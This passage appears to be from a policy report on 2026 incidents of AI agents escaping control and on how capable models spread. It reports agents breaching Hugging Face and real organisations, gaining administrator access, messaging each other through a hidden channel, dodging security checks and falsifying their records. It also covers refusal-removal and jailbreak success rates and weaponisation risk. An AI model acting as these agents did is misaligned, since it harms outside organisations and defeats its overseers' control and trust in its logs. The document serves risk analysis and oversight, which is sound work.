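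The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent declined to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. But such objections rarely changed what the agents did. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts searched for any attempt to alert a person. The search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting someone, and none in which an agent tried.

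### How it ended

The attack wound down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It announced the intrusion three days later without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

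OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July over a different case, in which agents had gained administrator access to part of its research infrastructure. Some of these agents ran on a different unreleased model. On 20 July investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two cases. OpenAI stopped the tests, deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and began to rebuild the compromised systems. It then shut down the research model and stopped training it. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

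OpenAI had earlier warnings. In May, agents left notes for one another in the same package service during ordinary training, and an internal team noticed some of this activity, as well as forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI wiped it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents were exchanging messages again by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

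The outside investigation has significant limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, could redact non-public information, and excluded the attack on its own infrastructure. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search them. They say they cannot rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, although the cases the investigators found were all small trials of the method. The general course of events is well established because OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records match, but the percentages for motives are much less certain.

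### Other incidents in 2026

Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all of which happened during security tests that it had mistakenly connected to the internet. An agent running on Opus 4.7 reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model compromised unrelated accounts before stopping. These three incidents involved breaches of three real organisations. In the fourth, an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information after its attempts to abort had failed.

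In August AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions, including attempts at social engineering, across 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. One run can contain several such actions, so fewer than 19 runs may have been affected.

An OpenAI agent also accessed non-public files on an Australian government system, apparently the Medicare portal, and wrote files to an internal server. Australia was conducting a forensic investigation at the end of September, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). By then OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time since July. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited in Parekh's *AI* (2026). Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported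 the same month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The incidents have continued since October. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

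AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian blog post relaying reporting by BleepingComputer, describes an experiment in which AI agents targeted a real website. On 20 October a research company, Trajectory Labs, gave about 40 agents a deliberately impossible task and repeatedly told them never to stop. The agents probed Epoch AI's live website for administrator credentials and confidential test records. Epoch noticed and set up a channel through which agents could message its staff. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

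California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, the state alleges that the company has internally acknowledged at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI disputes the allegations as presented and says it has added safeguards. The state also alleges that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the July attack.

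The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, its highest rate so far. But the count rises when people look harder for incidents, as many did in July and August. Rumours also spread. When several American companies and the aviation regulator had outages in November, the Homeland Security Secretary passed on a suggestion that superintelligence might be to blame. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigators instead traced the problems to causes such as a router installation and a software bug.

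### Two readings

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks these events show that loss of control has already begun. He told an audience in November that OpenAI had lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents, and that something similar could happen in financial markets. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet.

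The other interpretation is that the same events were software faults with ordinary explanations. Breakthrough Journal attributes the Hugging Face attack to tactics that training had rewarded, impossible tasks, huge computing budgets, a poorly secured test environment and disabled safeguards. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". Narayanan and Kapoor's general position fits this interpretation, as does Summerfield and colleagues' warning about reading human intentions into anecdotes.

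The sceptics are probably right about the causes. OpenAI's training records show where much of the behaviour came from, and nothing in them implies that the agent has a will of its own. But none of the four premises is about volition. If training has made an agent likely to deceive its grader, it can do so without wanting anything.

The essay also claims that every high-profile incident involved models in settings designed to test their limits, which is only partly true. Agents exchanged the notes in May during ordinary training, on tasks such as completing a spreadsheet, and OpenAI's long-running model failed while staff were using it. The essay's narrower claim, that there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards, is better supported. All the worst cases involved tests, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had deliberately removed the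 protections.

A misconfigured test was to blame, which is also not very reassuring. OpenAI is one of the richest AI companies and had just dealt with agents compromising the same service, yet it restarted the tests without permanently closing off the message board. If control depends on correct configuration, configuration mistakes are part of the risk.

Russell uses "loss of control" more loosely than the definition adopted earlier, which also requires that people have no clear way to regain control. OpenAI lacked reliable control of its agents for at least eleven days, but it could stop them once it knew what they were doing. The incident was a serious warning sign, but it did not yet meet that definition.

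If broken tasks and weak test environments are the main cause of the incidents, incidents should become rare as developers fix those flaws. If training is producing a more general disposition, incidents should continue in new forms. The Trajectory Labs experiment fits the first explanation, since an impossible task and an order never to stop produced much the same behaviour as in July. The email scripts fit the second a little better, because OpenAI tentatively attributes them to a side effect of safety training rather than an impossible task. Two cases are far too few to show which explanation is right.

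### Why the fourth premise remains untested

The incidents strongly support the first premise, at least for computer networks. Hundreds of agents worked together on a project for days and gained access that nobody had given them. The incidents partly support the second premise, since they show unintended behaviour that training had strengthened, but not goals that persist across settings.

The evidence on the third premise is mixed. Agents often tried to get past automated security checks, and many worked on ways to falsify their own records. However, Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs of attempts to hide from people, and those were mostly aimed at Hugging Face. When the remaining agents found on 13 July that their access no longer worked, some decided to wait. The investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done anything more harmful under other conditions.

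No incident has tested the fourth premise, because in none of them did a system keep resisting people who were trying to shut it down. OpenAI took a long time to respond in July because it did not know what was happening. Once it found out, it began containing the agents within hours, and the models were running on computers it controlled. A proper test would require releasing a system that resists shutdown and has copies out of reach, which nobody could responsibly do. AISI's component tests, and drills that measure how quickly a company can find and stop its own agents, can cover only parts of the premise.

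Those parts are not easy, even with models that do not resist. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that all work involving the research model's family had stopped. Six days later, it found another version from the same family still running and shut that down too.

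## How capable models spread, and how fast

OpenAI could shut down its agents in July because they ran on computers it controlled. A developer loses that option once somebody else has a model of similar ability on their own machines. Others can get such a model in several ways.

### Five routes

Capable models spread most directly when a developer publishes their weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.2. The developer cannot undo this, and the only safeguard left in place is refusal training.

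Theft gives the thief much the same thing, though fewer people may end up with it. A government that stole a frontier model would have little reason to share it. The thief might also get an internal version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The distiller collects a large number of answers from the original model, without obtaining its weights, and ends up with a different model that has much of the original's ability at lower cost. Whether the new model also refuses dangerous requests depends on which answers the distiller collects and keeps.

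An organisation can also build a comparable model without copying anyone. This gets cheaper as chips and training methods improve, and the builder decides what safeguards to add, if any.

Finally, people can use a closed model through an online service. This probably reaches the most people, but the developer's safeguards stay in place and the developer can ban customers. Banned users can return, though, and in one of Anthropic's biology cases the operator was back within days.

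| Route | Who gains access | Do the safeguards come too? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Only refusal training, which users can remove | No |
| Theft | The thief, and anyone the thief shares with | At most refusal training | No |
| Distillation | Whoever trains the new model | Only if the new model learns to refuse | It can stop further collection of answers, but the new model remains |
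| Independent rebuilding | The builder | Only those the builder adds | No |
| Online service | Customers | Yes | Yes, though banned users may return |

The routes can also combine. Somebody can collect a closed model's answers from an online service, distil them into a new model and publish the new model's weights. The closed model's abilities can then reach the public without anyone stealing its weights.

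### Measuring the lag

Researchers usually measure how fast capable models spread by how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. This lag reflects the combined effect of rebuilding, distillation and publication, but not thefts that stay secret.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. For each day in that period, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It counted the time since that date as the day's lag.

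Epoch decides whether one model is significantly better than another by resampling its benchmark results many times and recalculating the index. It counts an open-weight model as caught up if that model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. This test is generous because a model that is probably worse can still pass, and noisier data makes the lag look shorter. If the open-weight model's main score must be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was five months older, scored 153.5. On the stricter test, K2.6 was therefore at least five months behind.

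AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones. It matches an open-weight model to a closed model with similar results and counts the months between their release dates. On 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier.

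The other model AISI tested, DeepSeek V4-Pro, was five months behind on the short tasks. On the 32-step network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on.

There are several other estimates. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares open-weight models with dated American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch index for cyber skills. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus tested ten security professionals to measure how long its tasks take people.

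| Estimate | What it covers | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | The best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
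| Lyptus, 2026 | Cyber | Open models in general | About 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is unclear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for cyber through most of 2025, and it has since narrowed. Epoch's measure of the lag in general ability averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and has since widened slightly. The two organisations measure different things, and one strong release could reverse either change.

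### How the lag can mislead

Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which could exaggerate the gap because a badly configured host can make a model look worse than it is.

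Epoch's index also leaves out models without enough public results. Leading labs sometimes hold back their strongest systems, so the true frontier may be further ahead than the published one.

Memorised code can also inflate scores. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so it isn't clear which way memorisation biases the comparison between open and closed models.

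A test that no model could have seen in training avoids this problem. The Israeli firm A Security generated new web applications with planted flaws and compared two Chinese open-weight models with five closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model. However, each model worked inside A Security's own four-agent system, and none of the five closed models came from Anthropic. The result shows that open-weight models can excel at a narrow task, though they may still lag several months behind closed models on longer attacks.

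A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) finds that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier on one general index. Both scored about 51, but the best closed model had already reached 60. An open-weight model can be a few months behind and still be much less capable if closed models have just made a large jump.

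### When an open-weight model finished AISI's attack

AISI's 32-step attack provides a rough check on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Mythos Preview, a closed model, first completed it in April 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, the first open-weight model should complete it between August and November 2026.

It happened sooner. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model completed the attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview did.

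Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and with so few attempts the difference could be luck. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 22 for Mythos Preview in April and 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. By that measure, Kimi K3 was closer to five months behind.

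Both answers are reasonable, but for different purposes. An attacker who can make many attempts needs only one to work. The average is more useful to defenders who want to know how reliable a typical attack would be.

Closed models have also improved since then. In December 2026 AISI reported results from a harder simulated network with automated security software and no planted route to the target. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The test had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, so with the same lag an open-weight equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat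 the largest recent jumps.

### Kimi K3 and the distillation dispute

Kimi K3 was weaker at writing exploits than at working through the simulated network. UK AISI and CAISI gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. It never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code, while the leading American models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Kimi K3 still did better overall than GLM-5.2, and its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack.

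The headline of The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. OpenAI had already said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the account records behind the claims.

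Distillation could plausibly produce this pattern. If a closed model blocks requests for exploits, a distiller will collect many examples of ordinary programming and few of exploit development, so the new model will be weaker at exploit development. But a company with fewer chips and less security experience could get the same scores without distillation, so the test results are poor evidence about how Moonshot trained its model.

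Any protection from this gap was brief. On 14 August Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, said it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests on the same kind of Chrome flaws, GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

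That nearly matches a model from April, but GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newest closed models. It completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's tests, the company's best result for an open-weight model. Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12 in separate, non-identical tests.

### Breakout timelines

Gladstone measured the danger of spread by the breakout timeline, the time needed to train a model from scratch that matches the best one. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it means the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. Gladstone's plan set a target of 18 months for a GPT-4 equivalent.

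GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that it took more than a year for an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, to match its ability. DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and was clearly better, scoring 133 on Epoch's index to GPT-4's 126. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the computing power used for GPT-4.

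The wait was fairly close to Gladstone's figure. But these dates measure how long the public waited for an open equivalent, not how long an actor would need to build one. Meta and DeepSeek already had chips, data and experienced staff when GPT-4 came out, and a government or company without these resources would probably have taken longer. But either company could have started its successful training run long after March 2023, in which case the work took less time than the wait.

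The target also has a problem that is easy to miss in the nuclear comparison, because a country that wants a bomb has to produce the material, whereas someone who wants a GPT-4 equivalent no longer has to train one. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 141 on Epoch's index in August 2025. The breakout timeline for GPT-4's level of ability is now roughly the time it takes to download a file. The timeline for current frontier models is still meaningful, but only until someone publishes the weights of an equivalent model.

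### What happens to the safeguards

Removing refusal training from an open-weight model takes few resources and leaves most of the model's abilities intact. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3, and it could still do most of its normal tasks.

People can often get past a model's safeguards without altering the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in this comparison, but government tests found similar weaknesses in other models. CAISI found that people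 who host GLM-5.2 themselves can get around its safeguards, and AISI overcame DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again.

Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks and used the time to test it with vetted security partners, which gave some defenders only a short head start. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary measure with OpenAI and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register to use their most cyber-capable models.

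A more durable approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models from scratch on data filtered to remove text about dangerous biology. The models were otherwise about as capable as usual. They also resisted learning the missing material through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, a far better result than earlier safeguards had achieved.

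This is probably the most encouraging result so far, but it has limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, so filtering offers less protection when the model has a search tool. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). And filtering may not work against cyber attacks, because they require many of the same skills as ordinary programming, which developers want their models to learn.

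Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology, to test how dangerous the model would be if someone tampered with it. This version did well on written questions and at identifying tacit knowledge, but fell far short of human experts at tasks such as finding faults in laboratory protocols. Other open-weight models already performed at or near its level, so OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without significantly advancing the frontier.

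Testing the worst version is sensible, since someone is likely to make it, but OpenAI could only test the worst version it knew how to produce. Later techniques might make the same weights more capable. The comparison with existing open-weight models is also weak because if every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, each release passes the test and the total increase can still be large.

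In modular training, a newer idea, the developer tries to confine dangerous knowledge to one part of the network and then leaves that part out of the published weights. Vetted users could still get the complete model. Any dangerous knowledge that ends up elsewhere in the network goes out with the public version. As with filtering, someone with the right data could also try to train the missing ability back in.

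### What limits the spread

Most people cannot run the largest open-weight models at home. GLM-5.3 Flash, the smaller version of GLM-5.3, has 320 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights alone take 320 gigabytes of memory, about ten times what a high-end consumer graphics card holds. Compression can reduce this, usually with some loss of quality.

Hardware requirements delay the spread of capable models only for a limited time, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year or less. People can also rent computing power or pay a company to host the model. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed Opus models. A hosting company could monitor its customers,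 but nothing in the model forces it to.

Training a new frontier model is much harder than running an old one. It takes a large supply of advanced chips and people who know how to use them, and few organisations have both. This scarcity has slowed followers less than one might expect. Epoch's figures suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for GPT-5, and it scored nearly as well about six months later. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, so the ratio could be far off.

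Because chips and skill are scarce, the open-weight frontier also depends on what a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, decide to publish. They don't publish every model; Alibaba, for example, offers Qwen3-Max only through an online service. If a few of these companies stopped publishing their best models, the measured lag could grow within months, although the models already published would remain available.

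## Whether wider access makes weaponisation more likely

A few of the people who gain access to capable models will want to kill others on a large scale. The argument that wider access makes weaponisation more likely starts from there, and in its simplest form it is a product:

Expected attacks a year = people with access × share who want mass harm × chance that one of them succeeds in a year

The figures in this table are invented and only show how the factors interact.

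| People with access | Share who want mass harm | Chance that one of them succeeds | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00001 |

In the top row, ten of the million people with access want to cause mass harm, and there is on average one attack a century. Limiting access to only a thousand people reduces that to one attack every 100,000 years. Making success a thousand times less likely, without changing access, has the same effect.

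The risk from wider access therefore depends heavily on whether the model removes the obstacles that stop attackers. If would-be attackers nearly always fail because they lack laboratory skill or materials, a model that supplies neither could reach a million people and add very little risk. If a later version removed that obstacle, the risk would be much greater even with the same million users.

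The formula wrongly treats its factors as independent. Someone planning an attack will try harder to get access to a model than a curious student would. If a restriction shuts out nearly all of the million users, but two of the ten would-be attackers steal or buy access, the expected number of attacks falls to 0.002 a year, a fivefold reduction instead of a thousandfold one. Careful vetting could also reduce attacks by more than the formula suggests, if it mainly excludes people who want to cause mass harm.

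Averages can also mislead. An average chance of one in 1,000 per attacker could mean ten people who each have that chance, or nine with no chance and one trained microbiologist with a chance of one in 100. In the second case, the risk depends almost entirely on whether the microbiologist has the model and how much it adds to what they already know.

### Many weak attackers or a few strong ones

Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson studied this question for biological weapons in *Who Should We Fear More* (Health Security, 2020). Their risk chain model divides an attack into steps, and an actor has to succeed at every one. They assume that an actor's chance of passing a step rises with power (roughly, skill and resources) along an S-shaped curve, and that powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones.

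If an actor passes each of N independent steps with probability p, the chance of completing the whole chain is p^N. For weak actors, whose p is low, this chance falls very quickly as the number of steps grows. In another invented example, 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance at every step, and a single strong actor has a 90% chance.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes among 10,000 weak actors | Expected successes for the strong actor |
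|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.73 |

When an attack takes five steps, the strong actor is the more likely source, even though weak actors are 10,000 times as numerous. Removing one step makes weak actors the more likely source. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same general conclusion that the expected perpetrator is a powerful actor, but that weak actors can quickly become more likely perpetrators as the number of steps falls.

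They also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mostly determines who succeeds. Suppose someone has a 90% chance at each of four steps and a 0.1% chance at the fifth. A model that made the four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance of success by only about half, while one that raised the hard step to 1% would multiply it by ten. The dispute over whether novices in the laboratory are held back by a lack of hands-on skill or a lack of good advice is therefore about which step is hardest.

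Governments are the most powerful actors, and public access to an AI model changes little for a government that can build or steal its own. Wider access matters more if AI reduces the number of steps a weak actor must complete, or if it gives a trained individual help that used to require a team. The model of an attack as a series of steps can't show whether either is happening, because nobody has measured how power varies among people who want to carry out a biological attack. It also treats the steps as independent, whereas a patient attacker might learn from a failure and try again.

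Nick Bostrom makes the most general version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most are harmless or mixed in their effects, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from simple materials.

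Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states have limited means of preventing crimes before they happen, and no body can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and there will always be a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it, so a technology that is both widespread and easy to use as a weapon leads almost inevitably to disaster.

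This is a valid warning about a technology that makes mass destruction easy, but it does not show that AI is such a technology. The trials so far fall well short of showing that a model lets an ordinary person build a weapon of mass destruction. The argument also does not establish how much warning people would get. Capability could increase gradually enough for governments to react, or one more improvement could remove the last difficult step.

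### What terrorists choose

Wider access makes weaponisation more likely when it reaches people who want to cause mass harm and would choose a weapon that AI helps them build or use. Terrorists mostly prefer weapons that already work. According to CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian, guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade.

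Byman and Subrahmanian explain this mainly by the consequences of failure. A new kind of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce resources and embarrasses the group, while extensive testing gives the authorities more chances to find it. Few members are scientists or engineers. They therefore expect AI to make low-level attackers modestly more competent, but not to increase sophisticated attacks dramatically.

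Groups that did try to use weapons of mass destruction have mostly done badly. Aum Shinrikyo, a well-funded Japanese cult with trained scientists, failed in its biological attacks before it released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sarin killed 13 people, far fewer than a competent attack could have. Al-Qaeda also put substantial resources into chemical and biological weapons without carrying out a major attack with them. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *25 Years After 9/11, the Next Global Shock Could be Worse* (2026) adds that the complexity of such a plot should help security services notice it.

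Homeland Security Newswire's *History of Hype and the Possibility of a Dystopian Future* accepts that terrorists after 9/11 managed only crude weapons of low lethality, but expects AI and synthetic biology to change this. Two of its reasons are that terrorists are often well educated and that warnings about the threat now come from AI industry leaders instead of politicians. The first is worth taking seriously, since people with scientific training may gain more from a model than novices do. The second is weaker evidence, because AI executives know much more about models than about terrorists.

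It is hard to tell how much of this history reflects the difficulty of making pathogens rather than a lack of interest in using them. If people choose guns because pathogens are too hard to make, a model that made pathogens easier to make would also lead more people to choose them, so two factors in the product would rise together. The 80% figure is also a share of attacks, not deaths. A catastrophe would be one very unusual attack, and the habits of ordinary terrorists are a poor guide to it.

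Groups that prefer cheap, reliable tools may still use AI, because a chatbot is cheap and takes little training to use. Homeland Security Newswire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, who said the group had used major AI systems since 2023 to make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and improve its security. A former commander said that trial and error can be fatal and that AI provides accuracy.

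Such accounts are hard to check, and nobody can say how deadly Boko Haram would have been without AI. They still count against the idea that terrorists use AI only for propaganda, but they are consistent with Byman and Subrahmanian's main claim, because the group seems to have used AI largely to make familiar weapons more effective. The interviewer accepts that none of these uses has yet reached the scale of a mass-casualty attack.

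### Which models criminals use

Most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models, George Balston writes in RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (September 2026). If open-weight models were already a major source of harm, one might expect them to account for most of it.

The number of recorded cases depends heavily on who can observe misuse, though. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that Anthropic could expose the biological research on its platform partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Nobody can monitor a model on a private computer in the same way. Suppose criminals use closed and open-weight models in 1,000 cases each. If developers detect 5% of the closed cases and the police uncover 0.5% of the open ones, the public record will show 50 cases with closed models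 and five with open ones. These rates are invented, but a difference in detection like this could easily make a common practice look rare.

There is limited evidence about the uses of AI that developers cannot see. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys studied thousands of open-model deployments over 293 days. Aaj News' *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* reports their warning that hackers could take over the computers running these models and use them to produce spam, phishing messages or disinformation. A criminal who did this would not need an account with a developer or their own hardware. The warning is about what hackers could do and does not measure how many crimes have occurred.

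The clearest evidence that offenders move to open models concerns child sexual abuse images. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) reports that people who make these images prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where there are few opportunities for moderation. Somebody planning mass murder would have at least as strong a reason to avoid being watched. But they might need a much more capable model, and the most capable open models are harder to run at home.

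Balston estimates that the hardware to run a frontier open-weight model released in July 2026 would cost £220,000 to £260,000 to buy, or £31,000 to £34,000 a month to rent. That price would stop most lone attackers, but not a successful extortion gang. Attackers can also use such a model without their own hardware, because many companies host open-weight models for a fee. Balston reviewed the public documentation of five prominent hosts, and none described a mandatory external filter on every request and response. An attacker can also compare hosts to look for one without such filters.

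Models without refusals are also easy to find. In November 2025 Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed their safeguards, and by October 2026 he put the figure at 15,000. These figures don't measure how many people use the models, many of which may be near-duplicates or too weak to help with anything serious. MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI tested 14 language models on long tasks that imitated real crimes. AISI found that text-based models gave little practical help with fraud, although uncensored open-weight models posed a higher risk than closed models with safeguards.

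Criminals may still prefer closed models because they work better or are more convenient. The attackers in Anthropic's September cases used Claude despite the risk of a ban. That preference could fade as open-weight models improve. Risky Business' *Open weight model advances make the Mythos debate moot* discusses an attacker who gave vague, low-skill prompts to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 and let the models fill in the technical details. It suggests the attacker could now get the same automation from Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. The claim is commentary rather than a test result, but it is plausible for routine break-ins.

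Criminals probably use closed models more than open ones currently, but the documented cases can't show by how much. These cases are even weaker evidence about people planning mass harm, who are far fewer than ordinary criminals and have more reason to hide.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Releasing an open-weight model may make little difference even if an attacker uses it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue for judging a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds, and set out six steps for doing so. They reviewed earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk for dangers such as cyber attacks and biological weapons.

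Here is how their steps might apply to one case, the publication of GLM-5.3's weights and the danger that an extortion gang uses the model to shut down many hospitals at once:

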